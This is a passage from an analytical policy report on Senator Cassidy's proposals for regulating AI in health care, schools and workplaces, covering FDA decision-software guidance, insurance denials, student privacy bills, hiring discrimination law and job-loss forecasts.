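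Guidance is also not binding. A company's duty to seek review comes from the statute, and the argument is about how to read it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
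- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not primarily rely on it.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition as excluding software for urgent decisions and software that gave a single answer rather than a list of options. Cassidy said in an April 2024 press release that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The 2026 committee paper repeats the complaint and warns that FDA review will probably slow digital health, but it does not mention sepsis.

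Cassidy has the stronger argument about urgency if only the wording of the four conditions counts, because none of them mentions time. But the FDA's practical point is strong, because a nurse who gets an alarm about a deteriorating patient may not have time to study how the software reached its conclusion. Cassidy himself used the sepsis model in 2023 to illustrate the danger of relying too heavily on algorithms, and he never explained who should check such a tool if the FDA does not.

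The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that this is a choice about enforcement, and that the agency did not change its reading of the statute. The FDA also moved its objection to software for urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, with much the same result. In one of its examples, the FDA would not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble in the next 24 hours. It would almost certainly regulate a sepsis alarm.

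The first of Cassidy's two device problems therefore remains, and it also affects tools that hospitals build for themselves. The 2022 guidance did not address these tools. A lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules told MedTech Dive that the agency has long avoided regulating the practice of medicine, but that vendors selling to several institutions would have to comply, so a sepsis alarm built by a hospital could face different rules from a similar one bought from a vendor.

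### Insurance denials

Cassidy says AI could help insurers, for example by approving claims faster, but he also cites a report that one insurer used an algorithm to deny thousands of claims at a time with a single click. He writes that Congress "must ensure that AI tools are not used to deny patients access to ...". This is one of his firmest statements on health, but he doesn't name a law that should prevent such denials or say whether existing law is adequate. The FDA could do little about them, because it doesn't decide what insurers must pay for.

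Cassidy's definition of AI uses the term "human-like," which would exclude a simple list of which tests go with which diagnoses. Yet an insurer could reject thousands of claims using only such a list. NHeLP, a legal advocacy group for low-income patients, asked Cassidy to cover all technology that makes decisions or helps people make them, including systems that follow fixed rules.

NHeLP's best example comes from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. In 2023 states were rechecking who was still eligible after a period of continuous coverage. Many of their computer systems tested whether a whole household qualified for automatic renewal, when they should have tested each person. Children who qualified lost their insurance because a parent didn't qualify. Some states had not known that their software worked this way.

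This supports the broader definition, since the children would have been no better off with simpler software. It also partly supports Cassidy's preference for existing law, because the correct rule was already in place but nobody had checked whether the software followed it.

NHeLP wanted constitutional due process to be the minimum standard. People would learn when a decision had used AI and what criteria it applied, and they could appeal or ask for an exception. Due process already protects people on Medicaid and other public benefits. It generally does not bind private insurers making decisions about their own customers, so Congress or the states would have to pass laws giving those customers similar rights. Because appeals come after the denial and a sick person may not have the energy to bring one, NHeLP also asked for testing and continued monitoring.

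### Health data outside HIPAA

Developers need large sets of health data to train AI, and some of it comes from consumer apps that HIPAA often does not cover. Cassidy adds that AI can help anonymize records but can also help identify the people in anonymized records. Identifying people this way is a problem even for hospital data, because HIPAA largely stops applying once a hospital has properly removed the identifying details.

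HIMSS wanted all identifiable health information to have the same protection, whoever holds it. It supported a Federal Trade Commission proposal to make health apps notify people of data breaches, which the commission adopted in 2024. An existing agency adapted an existing rule, much as Cassidy recommends, but notifying people of a breach doesn't prevent it. HIMSS also asked for voluntary, industry-led standards, which fits poorly with its call for equal legal duties. NHeLP was more concerned about people who seek abortions, addiction treatment or mental health care, and who may avoid care if they fear exposure.

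Cassidy pursued health privacy further than most of the white paper's other subjects. He issued a separate request for comments on it in September 2023 and published a report in February 2024. In November 2025 he introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would extend privacy protections to health data that HIPAA does not cover, such as data from apps and smartwatches. The bill applies whether or not a company uses AI.

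### Who is liable?

The white paper lists several parties who might be responsible when medical AI injures someone: the original developer, the most recent developer, the clinician or somebody else. In one question, Cassidy also suggests "a regulating body", which would be a large change because patients can rarely sue the FDA for clearing a bad product. He argues that doctors and hospitals need a predictable answer before they will adopt these tools, but does not offer one.

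Epic's dispute with the Michigan researchers shows why it is hard to decide who is to blame when a model contributes to harm. If a nurse ignores an alarm that is usually false and the patient dies, the family could blame the nurse, the hospital that chose the threshold, or the company that built the model. The company could reply, as Epic did in response to the research, that the hospital should have tuned the model first.

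The FDA's choice of review process also affects these lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have gone through the FDA's strictest review. Devices cleared through the 510(k) process generally lack that protection. Moving more AI devices into the stricter process could make them safer but leave injured patients with fewer people to sue.

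The American College of Radiology asked that any penalties for biased decisions take account of whether the doctor could have found out about the bias. HIMSS reported little consensus on oversight and wanted Congress to convene experts to recommend legal standards for retesting models. A court could at least judge a hospital or developer by such standards. None of the 15 recommendations at the end of the 2026 committee paper concerns liability for AI.

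## Schools and workplaces

Cassidy mostly asked questions about schools and workplaces, and as chair of HELP he answered some of the school questions with bills.

### Shortcut or sparring partner?

Cassidy worries that students will let AI do the thinking an assignment should teach. A chatbot can write an essay, prepare a debate argument or construct a mathematical proof. He thinks it could also help students who criticize the reasoning in its essays or ask it for hard questions about their own arguments. He writes that AI will be either a shortcut or "an incredible sparring partner", and asks what would make it the latter.

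Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this contrast in an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. During math practice, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest had no AI. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent higher with the hint version than without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practiced without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower, and those who had used the hint version scored about the same.

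The hints prevented the harm, but they didn't make students measurably better at doing math on their own. In his testimony to HELP, *AI and the Future of Learning*, Bailey (2025) cited the 127 percent figure and added only that retention required safeguards.

Cassidy's example of a sparring partner is Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, which guides students toward an answer through questions. Bailey reported more than five million interactions with it in a month, and said students who master more skills on Khan Academy's platform tend to score higher on outside tests. That is weak evidence, since diligent students would probably master more skills and score higher anyway. Bailey's better example was Tutor CoPilot, which advises human tutors while they teach. In a randomized trial with 1,800 students, it raised mastery of the material by 4 percentage points, and by 9 points among students whose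 tutors had low ratings.

Cassidy cites Georgia State University as an example in higher education. In 2003 its graduation rate was 32 percent, and the rate was 10 points lower for low-income students with federal Pell grants than for other students. The university began using data to identify students at risk of not graduating, so that advisers could contact them early, and it used chatbots to send students individual messages. Cassidy writes that the graduation rate rose and that race and income no longer predict success there. However, Georgia State also hired dozens of advisers and gave small grants to students who had run short of money, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the software's effect.

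Cassidy expects "growing pains" like those that came with the internet and tablets, and wants school leaders to train their staff. Some senators now find the history of tablets less reassuring. At a HELP subcommittee hearing in June 2026, Erin Mote, who leads an education technology nonprofit, said there were "no causal studies on long term impact on social or cognitive development", according to KOTA's *Lawmakers wrestle over whether AI can make the grade in America’s classrooms* (2026).

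### New York's ban

The white paper describes New York City's ban on ChatGPT as "a decisive step" by the country's largest school district, citing a Guardian story from January 2023. But in May, four months before the paper came out, the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, announced in the education news site Chalkbeat that the city was dropping the ban. The reversal would have been a good example for Cassidy's own argument against hasty rules.

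In September 2026 New York restricted AI again, banning student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's new rule covers many more tools than the old one but doesn't apply to high schools.

A Stanford review that Education Week covered in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) supports Cassidy's contrast, with reservations. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A ban on all student use doesn't distinguish between the two. But a district may reasonably decide that it can't tell which use is happening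 in a classroom of ten-year-olds, and there is too little evidence to prove it wrong.

### Who should make the rules for schools?

Cassidy asks what role the federal, state and local governments should each have. States already set academic standards, and districts choose most classroom software. The federal government attaches conditions to its funding and enforces privacy and civil rights law, but federal law bars the Department of Education from dictating a curriculum. Vilcarino (2026), in *At U.S. Senate Hearing, a Call for AI That Protects ‘Human Judgment’*, reported that witnesses at the June hearing also looked to state and district leaders to press for guardrails.

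The software trade association SIIA wanted federal AI law to override state law in general, but told Cassidy that education was different. It recommended giving state and local officials the knowledge to choose AI tools, and having schools vet off-the-shelf chatbots before using them. It said FERPA, the student records law, requires AI products under contract with schools to protect student data like any other product, and noted that some states regulate the vendors directly.

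Cassidy also asks what "refusal" looks like in a classroom, meaning when a teacher should reject an AI system's advice. SIIA described an essay-scoring system from one of its members, Cambium Assessment. The software sends unusual or borderline essays to human scorers, along with a random sample as a check, and educators who disagree with a score can request another score. SIIA's school safety example, GoGuardian's Beacon, is harder to judge. It scans students' searches, email and social media on school-issued technology for signs of suicide or self-harm. Beacon might save a life, but it also gives a company very sensitive information about children, so Cassidy's questions about safety and privacy need to be answered together.

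The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents research universities, mainly urged continued federal support for AI research. IEEE SA (2023), which writes technical standards for the engineering profession, warned that rigid regulation could hinder innovation and offered its own standards instead, though its standard for student data was still a draft.

### Cassidy's bills for schools

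Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the U.S. Senate's *RAISE Act of 2025* (2025), with Cassidy and the Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester as cosponsors. Federal law requires states to have standards in math, reading and science, and lets them add standards in any other subject. The bill's one operative sentence would insert "including standards for artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" after that permission. States can already write such standards, so Congress would only be suggesting that they do so, without funding or requiring it.

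Cassidy's own bill would do far more. The U.S. Senate's *LIFE with AI Act* (2025), which he introduced on 28 October 2025, would amend FERPA and make several new duties a condition of federal education money:

- Schools would publish the privacy terms of a technology contract involving student records for at least two weeks before signing it.
- Vendors would have to certify that they comply with student privacy law. The education secretary could investigate complaints and put violators on a public list for up to five years.
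- Schools would have to forbid the use of student photographs to train facial recognition systems without parental consent.
- Parents could opt out of the release of "directory information", such as a child's name and address, with a form that takes no more than five minutes.

The bill would also widen FERPA's definition of an education record from material "directly related" to a student to any data "related to" a student. This would include data held by a company working with the school. A transcript of a child's conversations with an AI tutor would qualify more clearly than it does now, and parents could ask to see it.

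The bill gives parents less control over AI itself than its supporters suggest. Its binding provisions concern data and contracts, although the Senate HELP Committee's one-page summary, *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act*, describes the use of AI as "optional". Only schools that want a new federal "Golden Seal" for privacy must have a system that tells parents about each tool, collects their consent and describes alternatives, and states can decline to offer the seal.

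In 2023 Cassidy asked only how schools handle personal information under FERPA. The white paper did not propose the bill's contract notice, vendor list or limits on facial recognition. These rules fit his preference for updating existing law, since an existing department would enforce most of them through an existing statute. The bill also reflects his concern about shortcuts, because it would give priority in a small-business research program to AI that doesn't reduce students' critical thinking.

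The bill does less to address Cassidy's concern about protecting large companies. Congress.wiki (2025), a site that tracks bills, warns that the compliance costs and public listing could push out small education technology firms. A safe harbor might help, because companies that join an approved private program would be presumed to follow student privacy law, but joining and passing regular assessments would still cost money.

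Learning Forward, an association for educators' professional learning, counted Cassidy's bill among the most substantive AI bills so far in *Wide array of AI legislation introduced* (2025). Neither bill had moved beyond referral to HELP by mid-2026, according to Congress.wiki and Congress Docket's *RAISE Act of 2025* (2025), although Cassidy chaired that committee. Both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. In July, Turner's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* (2026) reported on 98 teenagers who had met in Boston to write their own rules.

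### Chatbots and children

On 30 September 2025, Cassidy (2025) and Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after reports that chatbots had influenced teenagers who killed themselves. They asked whether ChatGPT verified users' ages, which conversations OpenAI prohibited, and whether people checked that children were not using the service. They also asked how the company tracked "adverse events", a medical term for harm to patients, what it learned from them, and how it kept prompts that violated its terms out of training. Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025) reported that Anthropic, Alphabet and Character.AI also received letters.

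The letter to OpenAI set a deadline of 15 October but created no rule. It does show a change in approach. The white paper's questions were about how schools use models that were not designed for children, whereas the letter's questions to developers are about the safety of the chatbot itself, wherever a teenager uses it. Regulation by field is difficult here because no school or clinic is responsible for a conversation a teenager has with a chatbot at home.

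Most of the legislation that followed went to other committees. In April 2026, bereaved parents lobbied the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees over Hawley's GUARD Act and a rival proposal, the CHATBOT Act, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

### A hiring screen under existing law

For workplaces, Cassidy names three concerns: discrimination, working conditions and job displacement. The law is most developed on discrimination.

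Suppose a hotel chain uses AI to score recorded video interviews, and the software passes 60 of 100 men but only 42 of 100 women. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Excluding the women intentionally would be disparate treatment. Even if nobody intended it, they may have a claim of disparate impact, because a neutral-looking test excluded them disproportionately. Under a rule of thumb the EEOC has used since 1978, a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign, and the women's rate here is 70 percent of the men's.

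Cassidy writes that the disproportionate exclusion is "the only concern" in such a case, but this leaves out the employer's defense. The hotel chain can try to show that the screen is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the women can win if the chain refused to adopt another method that would have served it equally well with less discriminatory effect.

The Americans with Disabilities Act can apply to the same software even without a comparison of pass rates. It bans tests that tend to screen out people with disabilities unless the employer can show that the test is job-related and necessary. Software that marks applicants down for avoiding eye contact may reject an autistic person who would have done the job very well. Cassidy gives a similar example of a personality test that scores optimism and rejects someone with depression. Employers also cannot ask about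 disabilities before making a job offer, so software that infers them could break the law too.

Cassidy leaves open whether these laws are sufficient. SIIA thought they provided a baseline and that Congress should add rules only where AI presents "a unique and unmistakable obstacle to longstanding policy goals". This test for when existing law has failed is clearer than anything in the white paper, but it would be hard for anyone seeking new rules to meet.

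Job applicants rejected by a ranking program may never learn that it exists, unlike those who take a written test, so they are unlikely to sue over it. New York City requires employers to tell candidates about certain automated hiring tools and to publish bias audits. Cassidy mentions that the city has an AI law but doesn't describe it. IEEE SA offered a draft standard on algorithmic bias that could make such audits more consistent, though employers would not have to follow it.

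In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Title VII still applies, and job applicants can still sue, but they have less help from the government.

### Monitoring at work

Cassidy writes that federal law is "largely silent" on the surveillance of workers. Courts generally allow it when the employer has a valid business purpose, and a few states limit it in places such as changing rooms. The main federal effort he cites is a 2022 memo in which the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel argued that intrusive monitoring could interfere with workers' right to organize. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

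By Cassidy's reasoning, this is the strongest case for new legislation in the labor pages because there is little existing law to adapt, but he doesn't propose a new law. He asks how employers view the labor board's interest in monitoring and how they are preparing for it, but not how workers view it.

Cassidy gives evidence of both benefits and harms from workplace monitoring. The retailer Marks & Spencer reported 80 percent fewer incidents at a distribution center after it introduced cameras and software that spotted unsafe behavior. UPS drivers in the Teamsters union said the company used surveillance to "harass and discipline" them. The same camera could be used for either purpose, depending on what managers do with the recordings. IEEE SA has completed a standard on how employers should collect, use and destroy employee data, but it is voluntary.

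Schwalb (2023) described the same pressures in hotels in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, which he prepared for Schumer's workforce forum two months after the white paper. He wrote that algorithmic management, robots and surveillance increasingly affected the almost 300,000 hospitality workers his union represents.

### The job forecasts, three years later

Cassidy's figures on displacement date from before or just after ChatGPT's release. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that automation could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk worldwide, and a 2020 World Economic Forum forecast that technology would displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and create 97 million. He adds that filling vacancies was the biggest problem for most companies.

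Goldman counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Jobs |
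|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2020 | Displaced by technology by 2025 | 85 million |
| World Economic Forum, 2020 | Created by 2025 | 97 million |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | At risk of automation worldwide | 300 million |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | US layoffs attributed to AI | 208,000 |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, 2026 | US white-collar shortfall against trend | 1.5 million |

These figures measure different things, so the small layoff count doesn't refute the 300 million. Layoff counts may also miss much of AI's effect because they exclude people who were never hired. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Burning Glass and RAISE US attribute the white-collar gap to reduced hiring and call AI a possible cause. Cassidy was right that white-collar work was increasingly at risk, but his remark about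 vacancies offers little to a graduate looking for a first office job. AI has also created work outside offices. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 above trend.

### Sanders's report and the October 2025 hearing

Bernie Sanders, by then HELP's ranking member, was much more pessimistic about AI than Cassidy. Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which he released on 6 October, warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. That is more than half of all jobs in the country, and the estimate came from a model based on ChatGPT, according to CHRO Association's *Senate Spotlights AI Regulation*. A chatbot's answers about which jobs AI can do are poor evidence of how many jobs employers will cut. Sanders also made an argument that doesn't depend on the estimate.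 His staff calculated that productivity had risen 150 percent since 1973 while the average worker's real wages fell by nearly $30 a week, so he wants workers to get more of the gains, through a 32-hour week without loss of pay, profit-sharing and taxes on robot labor. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, objected that most of these were old goals in a new setting. That doesn't make them wrong, and workers could benefit from them even if AI destroyed far fewer jobs.

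Three days later HELP held a full committee hearing on AI, patients, workers and families. Carlos Aramayo, who leads a UNITE HERE local in New England, testified that hotels were eliminating whole job classifications, including front desk workers and phone operators, according to MeriTalk. Bailey wanted transparency for tools children use and research on AI that supports learning. The Council for Exceptional Children's *Senate AI Hearing Includes Bipartisan Agreement, Guardrails Needed in Education* (2025) reported broad agreement on safeguards. The parties were further apart on work, where Democrats stressed protection for workers and Republicans stressed innovation. Cassidy predicted disruption but said many expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, and he emphasized training. He repeated that "one-size-fits-all" regulation would not work, then added, "But something is needed,"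 according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI’s Impact on American Families*. He also called for safeguards "between AI and workers" but did not say what they should be.
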